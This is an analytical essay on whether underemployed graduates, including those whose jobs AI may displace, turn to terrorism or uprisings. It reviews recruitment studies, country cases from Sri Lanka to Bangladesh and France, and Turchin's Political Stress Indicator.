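One explanation for a high share of graduates in terrorist groups is that the groups can choose their recruits. Urdal and the other reviewers think this is likely. If so, a group's members are a misleading guide to who wants to join. In an invented example, a country has a million young men, 10% of them graduates, and one in a thousand is willing to join a terrorist group, among graduates and non-graduates alike. The group has 1,000 volunteers, including 100 graduates, but needs only 50. If it picks 25 graduates because they are better at planning and at passing unnoticed abroad, half its members will have degrees even though graduates are no more willing to join than anyone else.

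Suppose a group needs 50 members and has 100 volunteers. If AI ruins graduates' careers and the number of volunteers doubles, the group may become more competent by choosing more carefully, but it would not grow, so the number of attacks might hardly change. An increase in people willing to commit violence would matter much more if the group were short of members, or if those people acted alone.

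In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists from the Muslim world. They largely rejected the explanation that groups recruit engineers to make bombs. They put more weight on the frustration of graduates who had completed demanding courses in countries with too few good jobs for them, and on a way of thinking that attracts some people both to engineering and to rigid ideologies. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had much better job prospects, was an exception to the pattern. The book provides some of the best evidence that disappointed graduates can turn to terrorism, though it concerns a few hundred people.

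*Explaining Recruitment to Extremism* (Cerina, Barrie and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,051 Islamic State (ISIS) recruits from nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa with 5,093 Sunni Muslim men from the same countries who did not join. The data on recruits come from leaked border forms that the men filled in when they entered ISIS territory, which recorded their education and previous work. The data on the other men come from ordinary surveys.

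Combining the two sources exaggerates how common recruits are, and the model has to correct for this. In its simplest form:

log-odds of being a recruit in the sample = log(P<sub>1</sub> ÷ P<sub>0</sub>) + effects of personal characteristics

P<sub>1</sub> is the share of all recruits who are in the sample, and P<sub>0</sub> is the share of everyone else who is in it. If the sample contains half of all recruits and one in 10,000 other men, recruits are overrepresented by a factor of 5,000. The first term accounts for this, so the remaining terms describe the real population.

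Cerina and colleagues counted men as low status if they were unemployed or did farm or manual work, and as relatively deprived if they also had a university education. Across the nine countries, high-status men were more likely to join, and a university education slightly increased the likelihood. The men most likely to join were unmarried 18-year-olds with high status and some university education who were no longer studying. They were about 23 times as likely to join as the average man, but only about 5 in 10,000 did. The rate was about 4 in 10,000 for otherwise similar men without a university education, so status mattered far more than education.

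In Tunisia, high-status men with a university education were the most likely to join. In Egypt, relatively deprived men were the most likely to join, as the grievance explanation predicts, but that estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 66 recruits.

This measure of status also misses most underemployment. A man in Nadia's position, with a law degree and a job managing a shoe shop, would count as high status because he is neither unemployed nor a manual worker. The study can therefore show that terrorists are not mainly unemployed graduates, but not that underemployed graduates are unlikely to become terrorists.

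The rates are more useful for forecasting than the ratios. If a government put every man with the profile most likely to be recruited under surveillance, 9,995 of every 10,000 men it watched would not be recruits. Even in Tunisia, where recruitment was exceptionally high, only about 4% of men with the most likely profile were recruited.

### Unemployment and insurgent attacks

Governments and armies have spent heavily on job programmes in war zones on the assumption that men join insurgencies because they have no work. If that is right, places with high unemployment should have more attacks.

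*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2011) tests the assumption that unemployment increases political violence by comparing survey estimates of local unemployment with attacks in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Places with higher unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces. Unemployment had no significant relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

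Berman and colleagues consider several explanations for why places with higher unemployment have less violence. Checkpoints, walls and patrols may prevent attacks while also keeping people from getting to work. Information may also be cheaper to buy where people are poor, so that soldiers hear about planned attacks in time to stop them. In both cases, unemployment would still leave men with less to lose by fighting, but the security measures or the information would have a larger effect on violence.

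All three countries already had insurgencies, so the study can show where fighting was worst but not whether a lack of jobs helped start it. It also covers unemployment among all workers, most of whom are not graduates. But areas with higher unemployment had less violence, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use unemployment as an early warning. Ives and Breslawski add that educated people rarely do the fighting. Graduates may matter more as organisers, propagandists and leaders, and a rebellion needs only a few of them.

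### Sri Lanka's two uprisings

Sri Lanka is the strongest case for the view that educated young people without suitable work can start an insurgency. It introduced free education in the 1940s, and by the late 1960s a slow-growing economy could not provide the office jobs that many school-leavers and graduates expected. The Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna (JVP, or People's Liberation Front), a Marxist party founded by the former medical student Rohana Wijeweera, recruited among them. In April 1971 its members attacked police stations across the island. The government regained control within weeks, after thousands of deaths.

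Soon afterwards, an International Labour Organization mission led by the economist Dudley Seers described a mismatch between the work young people had been educated to expect and the work available. This is close to the AI forecast, but few of the rebels had been to university. Most were rural Sinhalese in their teens and twenties with secondary schooling. Students and graduates were more prominent among the leaders.

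The second uprising, from 1987 to 1989, was much bloodier. The JVP murdered politicians and officials and enforced strikes by threatening workers. Security forces and death squads killed huge numbers of suspected JVP supporters. Estimates of the death toll run to tens of thousands. The uprising ended after the army captured and killed Wijeweera in November 1989.

Educated unemployment was common to both JVP uprisings in Sri Lanka, but it cannot explain their timing. The JVP did not rise up in the mid-1970s, when unemployment was higher than in the late 1980s, partly because the government had just crushed the first uprising and imprisoned its leaders.

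The JVP also needed an organisation, which in both periods it had spent years building in schools, universities and villages, and a grievance that went beyond work. Many well-paid jobs required English, which rural Sinhalese schools taught badly, and politicians gave public posts to their supporters. A presidential commission on youth reported in 1990 that young people deeply resented this favouritism.

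The second uprising had two further causes. In 1983 the government banned the JVP, blaming it, on little evidence, for riots against the Tamil minority. The party had run in the previous year's presidential election but could no longer campaign legally. Then in July 1987 the government signed an agreement with India that brought Indian troops to the north and east, where Tamil separatists were fighting for independence. The JVP presented itself as defending the nation against a foreign army, which appealed to people with no interest in graduate employment. By then the war in the north had already stretched the security forces.

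Rich democracies where AI threatens graduate jobs have few of these conditions. Their security forces are stronger, opposition parties can operate legally, and no foreign troops are stationed there against the wishes of much of the population. If any of this changed, the Sri Lankan case would become more relevant. The JVP returned to elections in 1994, and its leader, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, won the presidency in 2024.

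## Countries where underemployed graduates rose up and countries where they did not

Sri Lanka had many educated young people without suitable work before both of its uprisings, as did Tunisia, Egypt and Bangladesh before theirs. But several countries with the same problem stayed fairly calm, so a list of only the uprisings proves very little.

### The trouble with studying only uprisings

Researchers who choose cases because an uprising happened there are selecting on the outcome, which makes any common condition look like a cause. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have high graduate unemployment, that ten have uprisings, and that the two are unrelated. About eight of the ten countries with uprisings will then have high graduate unemployment, and someone who studies only those ten may well conclude that it caused the uprisings. Comparing them with the other 90 countries would correct the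 mistake, because about 72 of those, also 80%, have high graduate unemployment.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from research on economic growth. Analysts had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control over workers, and concluded that controlling workers helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In a sample of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

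The East Asian sample was misleading because the whole region grew unusually fast, so choosing countries by region was almost the same as choosing them by growth. Studies of the Arab world in 2011 have a similar weakness, since the region had far more uprisings than usual that year.

Including a few calm countries in the comparison can show that poor graduate prospects are not enough by themselves to cause a revolt, and it gives some idea of what else is necessary. It cannot give a probability of revolt, because famous cases are not a random sample.

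### Tunisia and Egypt, 2010–2011

*Youth Employment and Economic Transition in Tunisia* (Boughzala, 2013) reports that unemployment among Tunisians with higher education rose from 14.0% in 2005 to 21.9% in 2009, before the revolution. Over the same period, it stayed at 13–14% among people with secondary education. *Tunisia*, a paper from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), puts the number of unemployed graduates at 66,200 in 2005 and 128,100 in 2008. The graduate unemployment rate reached 29.2% in May 2011, but by then the revolution had destroyed many jobs, so this figure cannot count as a warning.

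National averages showed no such warning signs. Total unemployment fell from 15.6% in 2000 to 13% in 2010, the poverty rate fell from 32.4% to 15.5%, and inequality declined. But the gains were uneven, and the poverty rate in the centre-west was still three times that of the capital, Tunis.

Tunisia's uprising began in the centre-west on 17 December 2010, when Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire after a dispute with local officials. People soon heard, falsely, that he was a university graduate, and evidently found this easy to believe. Ten days later, *The Complications of Unemployment in Tunisia* (Achy 2010) described graduates who had given up on suitable work and were running tiny informal businesses or emigrating. In Achy's view, the previous generation had given up freedom of expression in return for secure jobs, while this one had neither. Protests spread to the coast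 and then to Tunis, and President Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 after the army declined to protect him.

Egyptians rose up on 25 January, encouraged by Tunisia and angry about police brutality. In Egypt's 2010 labour survey, as published by the American University in Cairo, 18.9% of graduates in the labour force were unemployed (932,300 of 4.93 million), compared with 9.0% of the whole labour force and less than 1% of people who could not read. President Mubarak gave up power on 11 February, when the generals decided that he had to go.

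The best evidence on who protested comes from the Arab Barometer, which surveyed representative samples of Tunisians and Egyptians in 2011. *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur, 2015) analyses the survey, in which about 16% of Tunisians and 8% of Egyptians said they had taken part.

In Tunisia, unemployed graduates were 4% of the people surveyed and 7% of the protesters, so roughly a quarter to a third of them must have taken part. That was well above the average, but most stayed away even from a revolution that succeeded. Several other groups were more prominent. Compared with a group made up largely of housewives, and after adjusting for age and sex, the odds of protesting were 3.6 times as high for students, 3.2 times as high for people in middle-class jobs, and 2.5 times as high for unemployed people with at least secondary education.

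In Egypt, the unemployed made up 5% of both the protesters and the population. People in middle-class jobs made up 55% of the protesters but only 25% of the population, and professionals such as lawyers and doctors made up 17% of the protesters but only 5% of the population. The unemployed may not have been overrepresented partly because 61% of Egypt's unemployed graduates were women, and men's odds of protesting were nearly three times as high as women's. The sample contains only 98 Egyptian protesters, so these percentages are rough.

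Beissinger and colleagues attribute the contrast to each government's policies. Mubarak had let public salaries and services decline, which hurt established employees, but had tolerated some independent associations, and 43% of Egyptian protesters belonged to one. Ben Ali had crushed independent associations and neglected the interior, so Tunisia's revolt was younger, more mixed and more dependent on the internet. People like Nadia, the law graduate in the shoe shop, joined both revolts, but the typical Egyptian protester was closer to the version of Nadia who practises law for very little money.

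Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt thought the revolts were mainly about the economy. When asked for the two main reasons citizens had protested, 77% of Tunisian protesters and 67% of Egyptian ones mentioned the economic situation, compared with 50% and 29% for civil and political freedom. The survey took place months after the events, so opinions may have shifted. Neither country's political opening lasted. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's elected president suspended parliament in 2021.

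### How much education explains about the Arab Spring

In the most influential economic account of the Arab Spring, *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), Campante and Chor argued that rapidly rising schooling and weak job markets had created the conditions for revolt. Eight of the 20 countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League. Many of the countries with the largest protests had above-average unemployment, while Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates expanded schooling but kept unemployment low and avoided mass protest.

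Campante and Chor also identify 19 countries outside the Middle East that combined large gains in schooling with high unemployment but did not join the wave of uprisings. These countries were much more democratic, with an average democracy score of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.1 for the eight Middle Eastern countries in the same group. Thirteen of the 19 changed their leader between 2005 and 2009, but among the eight only Iran and Iraq did. The same pressure may therefore lead to ordinary election defeats in democracies and to revolts elsewhere.

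Beissinger and colleagues object that Egypt and Tunisia had similar levels of schooling and unemployment, so the theory should predict similar crowds, but the crowds differed. This is a strong objection to an explanation based on unemployed graduates, but a weaker one to Campante and Chor's own argument about opportunity cost, which fits underpaid Egyptian professionals quite well. However, the article's measures cover unemployment and schooling in the whole population, so they cannot show whether graduates in particular mattered.

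*Talking about the Revolution* (2012), a review of the competing explanations, casts more doubt on economic causes. Graduate unemployment averaged 17.4% across the Arab countries on the Mediterranean in 2009, more than double the rate for workers with little or no schooling. But only one in seven job-seekers had a degree, and conditions in Egypt and Tunisia seemed to be improving slightly before the revolts. Syria's first protesters were disproportionately rural and working-class, and Libya's protests divided the country by region.

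Campante and Chor also wrote that they would not be shocked by instability in Kazakhstan, the one undemocratic country among the 19. In January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off riots there that killed more than 200 people, though the president stayed in power with the help of Russian-led troops. Campante and Chor warned that China might become less stable if growth failed to produce enough jobs for its graduates. China has since had a shortage of graduate jobs but has not become less stable.

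### Bangladesh, Nepal, India and France, 2024–2026

Bangladesh comes closest to a full graduate uprising. The Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Youth Unemployment Paradox* (2025) shows unemployment among people with tertiary education rising from 4.9% in 2010 to 12% in 2022. Their share of all the unemployed rose from 9.7% in 2013 to 27.8% in 2022, partly because the labour force included far more graduates. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that their unemployment rate rose further, to 13.11%, in 2023.

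In June 2024 the High Court set off the protests by restoring a quota that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of people who had fought for independence in 1971. Hundreds of thousands of graduates compete for a few thousand senior civil service posts each year, and many suspected that the quota favoured supporters of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Students began protesting in July. After police and the ruling party's student wing attacked them, workers, parents and opposition supporters joined the protests. The Supreme Court cut the quota to 5% within weeks, but by then protesters cared more about the killings than the quota. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died. Hasina fled on 5 August, after the army made clear it would not shoot crowds to enforce a curfew.

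Bangladesh's graduate unemployment rate hardly changed in 2024. The Daily Star's *Employment growth remains stalled as opportunities fail to expand* (2025) gives a rate of 13.5%, and the number of unemployed graduates fell by 20,000. A forecast based on a sudden rise in graduate unemployment would have missed that year's uprising.

Nepal's government fell even faster. Lichtenberg reports that it banned 26 social media platforms in September 2025, when young people were already sharing videos of politicians' children flaunting their wealth under the label "Nepo Kids". Police shot protesters, crowds burned government buildings and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned within days. At least 76 people died. The army then took control of the streets and negotiated with the protesters, and a former chief justice led an interim government. Youth unemployment was about 21%,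 but many of the protesters were still at school or university. Corruption and privilege are better documented as motives than graduate underemployment.

India's figures for young graduates were worse, but the political damage was smaller. In May 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant likened some activists and unemployed young people to "cockroaches", and later said he had meant people with fraudulent degrees. Abhijeet Dipke, a 30-year-old graduate of Boston University, responded by starting the Cockroach Janta Party, a parody of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The parody grew into a protest movement whose main complaint was that national examination papers kept leaking, including those for the test that selects medical students. The education minister resigned in July, but Prime Minister Narendra Modi stayed in office.

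Indians were also recently able to express their discontent in an election. Packer (2024), in *Are universities to blame for rising youth unemployment in Asia?*, notes that Modi did worse than expected in 2024 after unemployment became a major issue. The economist Santosh Mehrotra told Packer that what happened to Hasina "could well happen to our leaders". So far, India has seen similar anger, but its government has not been overthrown.

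France belongs on this list only loosely. High-school students began walking out in mid-September 2026 over teacher shortages, classes that sometimes exceed 40 pupils, and Parcoursup, the national platform that allocates university places. They are worried about getting into university, and few have reached the stage at which they might lose a graduate job to AI. French students have won concessions before without bringing down a government. In 2006, they and the trade unions forced the government to drop a law that made it easier to dismiss young workers.

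AI played no visible part in starting any of these protests, even though all four began after ChatGPT's release. Three were about how governments ration public jobs in Bangladesh, places at medical schools in India and places at universities in France. Sri Lanka's young rebels had a similar complaint about favouritism in public jobs. Protesters know whom to blame and what to demand when a ministry sets an unfair rule, but they have no obvious target when a thousand private firms each hire two fewer trainees. AI could become a similar cause if a government used it to replace civil servants or mark examinations, but the grievance would again be against the state.

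### China and South Korea

China has had more unemployed young people than any of the countries whose governments fell. The official youth unemployment rate reached a record in June 2023, and the government responded by suspending its publication. University enrolment had risen from 8% of the relevant age group in 2000 to about 60%, according to Packer, and almost 12 million students were due to graduate in 2024. The best-known reaction was "lying flat", a slogan for refusing to compete for exhausting jobs.

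Chinese students do protest. In November 2022, students on many campuses held up blank sheets of paper in demonstrations against Covid restrictions. Police detained participants, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Workers demanding unpaid wages and buyers of unfinished flats protest much more often. But China has no national movement about graduate jobs, and the authorities work hard to prevent one by censoring calls to gather and arresting organisers early.

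The Chinese government also gives graduates some hope of better work. It has expanded postgraduate places and pressed state-owned firms to recruit, and more than three million people applied for roughly 40,000 national civil service posts in the 2025 round. Most applicants fail, but those studying for the next year's exam have a reason to stay out of trouble. Many other graduates live with parents who own their home and have only one child to support.

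South Korea's problem is easy to miss in its youth unemployment rate, which was 8% in 2021, below the average of 12% for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But only 44% of young Koreans had jobs, nine percentage points below the OECD average, and graduate unemployment had grown over the previous decade while the rates for others stayed fairly stable. Packer cites reports that young Koreans who can't find the work they hoped for leave the labour market. Others take further degrees or spend years preparing for company entrance tests, usually at their parents' expense.

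Two South Korean presidents have nevertheless lost office in the past decade. Millions marched against Park Geun-hye in 2016 over a corruption scandal that included preferential admission to a leading university for the daughter of Park's confidante, and the Constitutional Court removed Park in 2017. The court removed Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025 for declaring martial law. Neither crisis began with graduate jobs, and both ended through set legal procedures and an election, so neither would confirm a forecast of instability from graduate unemployment.

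South Korea in 1960 was one of Huntington's examples of a graduate surplus. Students brought down the government that year, after an election was rigged and police shot demonstrators. The country has since become rich and democratic, so young people have much less reason to see street protest as their only means of removing a president.

### Spain and Greece after 2008

Spain and Greece are the most useful comparisons for rich democracies, because their graduates suffered a far greater shock than AI has caused anywhere so far. In 2013, more than half of economically active people under 25 were unemployed in both countries. The rate was lower among graduates of all ages, at roughly one in six in Spain and one in five in Greece.

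On 15 May 2011 demonstrators, many of them students and graduates, occupied the Puerta del Sol in Madrid, and the movement spread to squares across Spain. In Greece, crowds repeatedly fought police outside parliament over spending cuts and tax rises that foreign lenders had demanded. Three bank employees died when protesters firebombed their branch in Athens in May 2010.

Voters then did much of what the crowds had asked for. Spain's governing Socialists lost heavily in November 2011. Podemos, a left-wing party with roots in the square occupations, formed in 2014 and joined a coalition government in 2020. Greece replaced its prime minister in 2011, 2012 and 2015, when the left-wing party Syriza won the election. The neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn, whose members carried out violent attacks, also entered parliament in 2012. But both countries kept their rules for choosing governments. Spain's main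 domestic terrorist group, the Basque separatist organisation ETA, even ended its campaign in October 2011, during the slump.

Emigration and family support eased the hardship in southern Europe. Greeks and Spaniards could work anywhere in the European Union, and hundreds of thousands left Greece, many of them graduates. Those who stayed often lived with parents or relied on a grandparent's pension. Emigration would help less if AI cut hiring everywhere at once, so southern Europe's experience may be somewhat too reassuring.

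### Jordan, a poorer country that bent

Jordan had most of the conditions that seemed to explain the revolts nearby. About 16% of economically active graduates were unemployed in 2010, and more than half the population was under 25. Educated Jordanians and Egyptians both ranked among the worst in the world for earning less than predicted. Campante and Chor find one hint that Egyptian graduates were worse off. Egyptians with some college education earned 13 times as much in the United States as similar people at home, compared with ten times for those with only secondary schooling. For Jordanians the two figures were 4.15 and 4.82, so college education did not increase the relative gain from moving there.

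Thousands of Jordanians began demonstrating in January 2011 over prices, corruption and unemployment. King Abdullah dismissed the prime minister on 1 February, raised public pay and subsidies, and promised political reform. Police mostly avoided lethal force. Protests over a tax bill forced out another prime minister in 2018, and the king again kept his throne. He could deflect blame by replacing a prime minister, an advantage that Ben Ali and Mubarak lacked because they were presidents who held all the power.

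Yom and Gause (2012) note that the Arab uprisings largely bypassed the monarchies, though Bahrain was a bloody exception. They attribute the monarchies' stability to broad coalitions of supporters, oil money and foreign backing rather than to special reverence for kings. Jordan has little oil, but the Gulf monarchies promised it billions of dollars in aid and employ many educated Jordanians, whose wages support families at home.

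### What separated the uprisings from the calm

The behaviour of the security forces best explains which governments fell. Soldiers stood aside or turned on the ruler in Tunisia, Egypt, Bangladesh and Nepal. They stayed loyal in Jordan, and China's army answers to the Communist Party. The soldiers' behaviour explains what happened after crowds formed, but it has little to do with why graduates joined them. It is also hard to predict, because officers may not know what they will do until they get the order.

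Repression fuelled some protests and prevented others. In Bangladesh, killings turned a complaint about job quotas into a demand for Sheikh Hasina's resignation, and in Nepal, shootings on the first day enraged the public. China has been more effective by stopping organisers before a crowd gathers. Tunisia's police state prevented independent organisations from forming, but when people took to the streets anyway, Ben Ali had nobody to negotiate with.

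Elections seem to protect a political system when they can change who governs. Spanish, Greek and Indian voters could vote their leaders out, whereas Bangladesh's main opposition had boycotted the election of January 2024 as unfair. Nepal fits this pattern less neatly because it held competitive elections, but the same few party leaders had taken turns as prime minister for years, and many young people saw little point in choosing between them.

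State hiring can reduce unrest, but it makes the government responsible for graduates' careers. Tunisia and Egypt had long employed graduates in large public sectors and then could no longer absorb them. Bangladesh kept its government jobs attractive, so their allocation became a political fight. In countries where most graduates work for private firms, including the United States, the government has promised graduates less and so has fewer promises to break.

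Emigration and family support are less convincing explanations for why some countries avoided uprisings. Greeks left in large numbers and Greece kept its constitution, but so many Tunisians and Nepalis also left before the uprisings in their countries that emigration alone cannot explain the difference. Remittances equal about a quarter of Nepal's economy. Parents support jobless children in nearly all of these countries, including those that had uprisings. Both emigration and family support probably make hardship more bearable, but neither reliably prevented an uprising.

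Any of these explanations could be wrong, because the cases are few and differ in many ways. The countries where governments fell were all poorer than those where AI now affects graduate hiring most visibly, and all but Nepal were much less democratic. Spain and Greece are the cases most like those countries, and there the result was protest, new parties and election defeats for governing parties.

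### Farm workers and threshing machines, 1830–1832

None of these uprisings began because machines took people's work. The best-measured uprising that did began in 1830, when farm workers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines, often in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Threshing grain by hand had provided much of their winter work, and the machines did it with far fewer people. Nearly 3,000 incidents followed over two years.

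In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements for farms and equipment to identify which parishes had threshing machines before the riots. Parishes with machines were much more likely to riot. Because farmers may have bought machines where relations with workers were already bad, Caprettini and Voth also used the share of heavy soil in each parish. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop for which threshing machines were most useful, so it made some parishes more likely to adopt them regardless of relations with workers. Parishes with more machines because of their soil also had more riots.

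The method assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat-growing areas may have differed in other ways, such as by offering less work in winter. Even so, the evidence that technology caused the unrest is stronger here than in any modern case of graduate protest.

The effect depended heavily on whether workers could find other work. Machines caused less rioting where other jobs were available nearby, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already impoverished labourers. This finding probably applies to AI better than the others do. A software developer who can become a teacher is in a similar position to a labourer living near a factory town. If AI closed many professions at once, graduates would be more like the labourers who had no other work available.

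Threshing machines displaced poor farm workers, few of whom had much schooling or could vote. These workers could lose their food for the winter, and they could reach the machine in a neighbour's barn and break it. Graduates have savings, votes and usually some other job, and they would find it much harder to break an AI system in a distant data centre.

The government crushed the riots, executing 19 people and transporting nearly 500 to Australia. But Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that the riots made nearby areas more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, though labourers had to wait another half-century for it.

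### The cases side by side

Figures for young people cover all levels of education, so they are not directly comparable with those for graduates.

| Case | Jobs beforehand | Trigger | Main participants | What happened to the government | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 2010–11 | 21.9% of graduates unemployed (2009) | Street vendor's self-immolation | Young people, students, workers, middle class | President fled; regime change | Army stood aside; no real elections |
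| Egypt, 2011 | 18.9% of graduates unemployed (2010) | Tunisia's example; police brutality | Middle-class employees and professionals | President fell; army back in power by 2013 | Generals abandoned the president |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 13.1% of graduates unemployed (2023) | Quota for public jobs | Students, then a much wider public | Prime minister fled | Killings widened the revolt; army would not shoot |
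| Nepal, 2025 | About 21% of young people unemployed | Social media ban; anger at privilege | Young people, many still studying | Prime minister resigned | Shootings; discredited parties; army negotiated |
| India, 2026 | 29.1% of young graduates unemployed (2022) | "Cockroaches" remark; exam leaks | Students and young job-seekers | Education minister resigned | Working elections; a concession |
| France, 2026 | Participants not yet graduates | Teacher shortages; university admissions | High-school students | Walkouts continuing in late October | Working elections |
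| China, since 2023 | Over 21% of urban young people unemployed (June 2023) | No national protest over graduate jobs | Mostly withdrawal and exam preparation | No change | Early repression; state hiring; family support |
| South Korea | 44% of young people employed (2021) | No uprising over graduate jobs | Mostly withdrawal and further study | Courts removed two presidents for other reasons | Elections and courts; family support |
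| Spain, after 2008 | About one in six graduates unemployed (2013) | Slump and spending cuts | Students, graduates and many others | Government lost election; new parties | Elections; emigration; family support |
| Greece, after 2008 | About one in five graduates unemployed (2013) | Lenders' demands for cuts | A broad cross-section | Repeated turnover; no regime change | Elections; emigration; pensions |
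| Jordan, 2011 | About 16% of graduates unemployed (2010) | Prices, corruption, Tunisia's example | Several thousand demonstrators | King replaced prime minister | Concessions; loyal forces; foreign aid; Gulf jobs |
| England, 1830–32 | Threshing machines removed winter work | Machines and low wages | Farm workers, not graduates | Riots crushed; electoral reform in 1832 | Troops and courts; few other jobs nearby |

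## The elite overproduction theory and its forecast for the 2010s

Underemployed graduates were common both in countries that had uprisings and in countries that stayed calm, so underemployment alone does not explain unrest. According to structural-demographic theory, a state is in danger when most people are falling behind, elites are competing for too few positions (which Peter Turchin calls "elite overproduction"), and the government is short of money and trust, all at the same time. In 2010 Turchin used the theory to forecast a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Protest did grow, and commentators who worry about AI and graduates now often cite the theory.

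### How the pressures reinforce one another

The political scientist Jack Goldstone developed the theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), drawing mainly on the seventeenth-century English Civil War. After a long period of strong population growth, England had too many workers and too many people seeking elite positions, and the state's finances weakened.

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a sudden trigger releases it. Nobody could have predicted that a Tunisian street vendor would set himself on fire in December 2010, but a researcher might have measured the pressure beforehand.

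Turchin (2013) turned the theory into equations in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*. When there are more workers than jobs, wages lag behind economic growth and employers keep the difference. Some commoners then grow rich enough to join the elite. As the elite expands, the average member's share shrinks, competition for public office becomes fiercer, and members spend more to keep up appearances. Some of the losers turn radical and become what Turchin calls counter-elites. Conflict among elites also makes it harder to govern, which weakens both trust in the state and the state's ability to manage its debts.

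In modern America, population growth is only one cause of lagging wages. Turchin adds immigration, globalisation, the entry of more women into paid work, and a shift in attitudes among business and political leaders, who became more hostile to trade unions in the 1970s.

### The Political Stress Indicator

Goldstone proposed a single index of these pressures, the Political Stress Indicator (PSI). Turchin's version is:

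PSI = popular hardship × elite competition × state weakness

Each factor is itself a product:

- popular hardship = (1 ÷ w) × share living in cities × share aged 20 to 29
- elite competition = (1 ÷ ε) × (e ÷ s)
- state weakness = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share who distrust the government

Here w is workers' pay divided by GDP per head, so 1 ÷ w rises when pay lags behind GDP per head. ε is the average income of the elite divided by GDP per head, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant. Cities matter because people can organise more easily there, and people in their twenties matter because Turchin considers them especially open to radical ideas.

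| Factor | Ingredient | Data for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Popular hardship | Workers' pay relative to GDP per head | Historical pay of production workers |
| Popular hardship | Share living in cities | Official historical statistics |
| Popular hardship | Share aged 20 to 29 | Census Bureau |
| Elite competition | Elite numbers and elite income | Calculated from workers' pay |
| Elite competition | Government employees per inhabitant | Left out of the modern index, as roughly constant |
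| State weakness | National debt relative to GDP | Treasury |
| State weakness | Distrust of the government | Pew Research Center polls, from 1958 |

Suppose each factor starts at 1, so the index is also 1. If elite competition doubles and the other factors stay the same, the index doubles to 2. If the government also halves its debt relative to GDP, the index stays at 1. In a country where popular hardship is only 0.2, doubling elite competition raises the index from 0.2 to 0.4, and competition would have to grow fivefold for the index to reach 1. A surplus of graduates should therefore matter much less where pay keeps up with the economy.

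Multiplying the factors is an assumption. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, point out that multiplication gives the factors equal weight and that no fundamental theory requires it. If the factors were added instead, a large enough surplus of graduates could produce a high score on its own. The index also has no natural scale. Turchin uses only its changes over time, so no particular value marks when a country is in danger.

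### An elite calculated from workers' pay

The elite factor is the one that matters most for a forecast about graduates, but it does not count graduates or anyone else. Turchin calculates elite numbers and elite income from w:

yearly change in e = μ<sub>0</sub> × (w<sub>0</sub> − w) ÷ w

ε = (1 − λw) ÷ e

The first equation makes the elite grow whenever workers' relative pay is below a reference level, w<sub>0</sub>, and the constant μ<sub>0</sub> sets how fast it grows. The second divides the output that does not go to workers among the elite, with λ, the share of the population that works, set at about 0.5. Turchin writes that the shape of the elite curve "is determined by the shape of the w-curve".

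For example, suppose that w falls from 1 to 0.8 and stays there for ten years, with Turchin's modern values of μ<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 and w<sub>0</sub> = 1. Elite numbers grow by 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.025 a year. If they started at 1 on the model's scale, they reach 1.25. Elite competition, which equals e² ÷ (1 − λw), rises from 2 to about 2.6, or by 30%. Popular hardship rises by 25%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Together, these two increases raise the index by 63%, although workers' pay is the only input that changed.

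The result depends heavily on the starting point. If elite numbers had begun at 0.1, the same ten years would take them to 0.35 and multiply elite competition by about ten. Elite numbers also affect competition both directly and through elite income, so doubling them quadruples competition. Stachowiak and Pasek criticise both features, and note that Turchin used a μ<sub>0</sub> of 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth with little explanation.

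Turchin checked the American result against other evidence. The model implies that the elite's share of the population roughly tripled after 1980. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million (in 1995 dollars) rose from 2.9% to 6.3%, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29% to 1.26%. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives rose from 1,233 in 2000 to 1,897 in 2010, then fell to 1,711 in 2012. These figures cover only wealth and candidacies, so they would not include Nadia, who has a law degree and works in a shoe shop, even though the theory is about people like her.

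Poland is a harder test because its statistics office publishes detailed figures on jobs and pay. Stachowiak and Pasek counted managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and a tenth of several other professional groups as the elite, and found that their count differed enormously from the model's. The modelled elite fell below zero by 2020 when they set it to match the real one in 1998. When they ran the model from 1950 instead, it put 93% of Poles in the elite around the end of communism.

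Yet that second run also produced an index that rose sharply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as the communist government fell. Elite competition had grown almost 200-fold since 1950 and debt tenfold, while popular hardship had barely changed. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the elite variable actually measures resentment over low pay, which builds up over years. If they are right, the index could be a reasonable guide to unrest without showing anything about surplus graduates.

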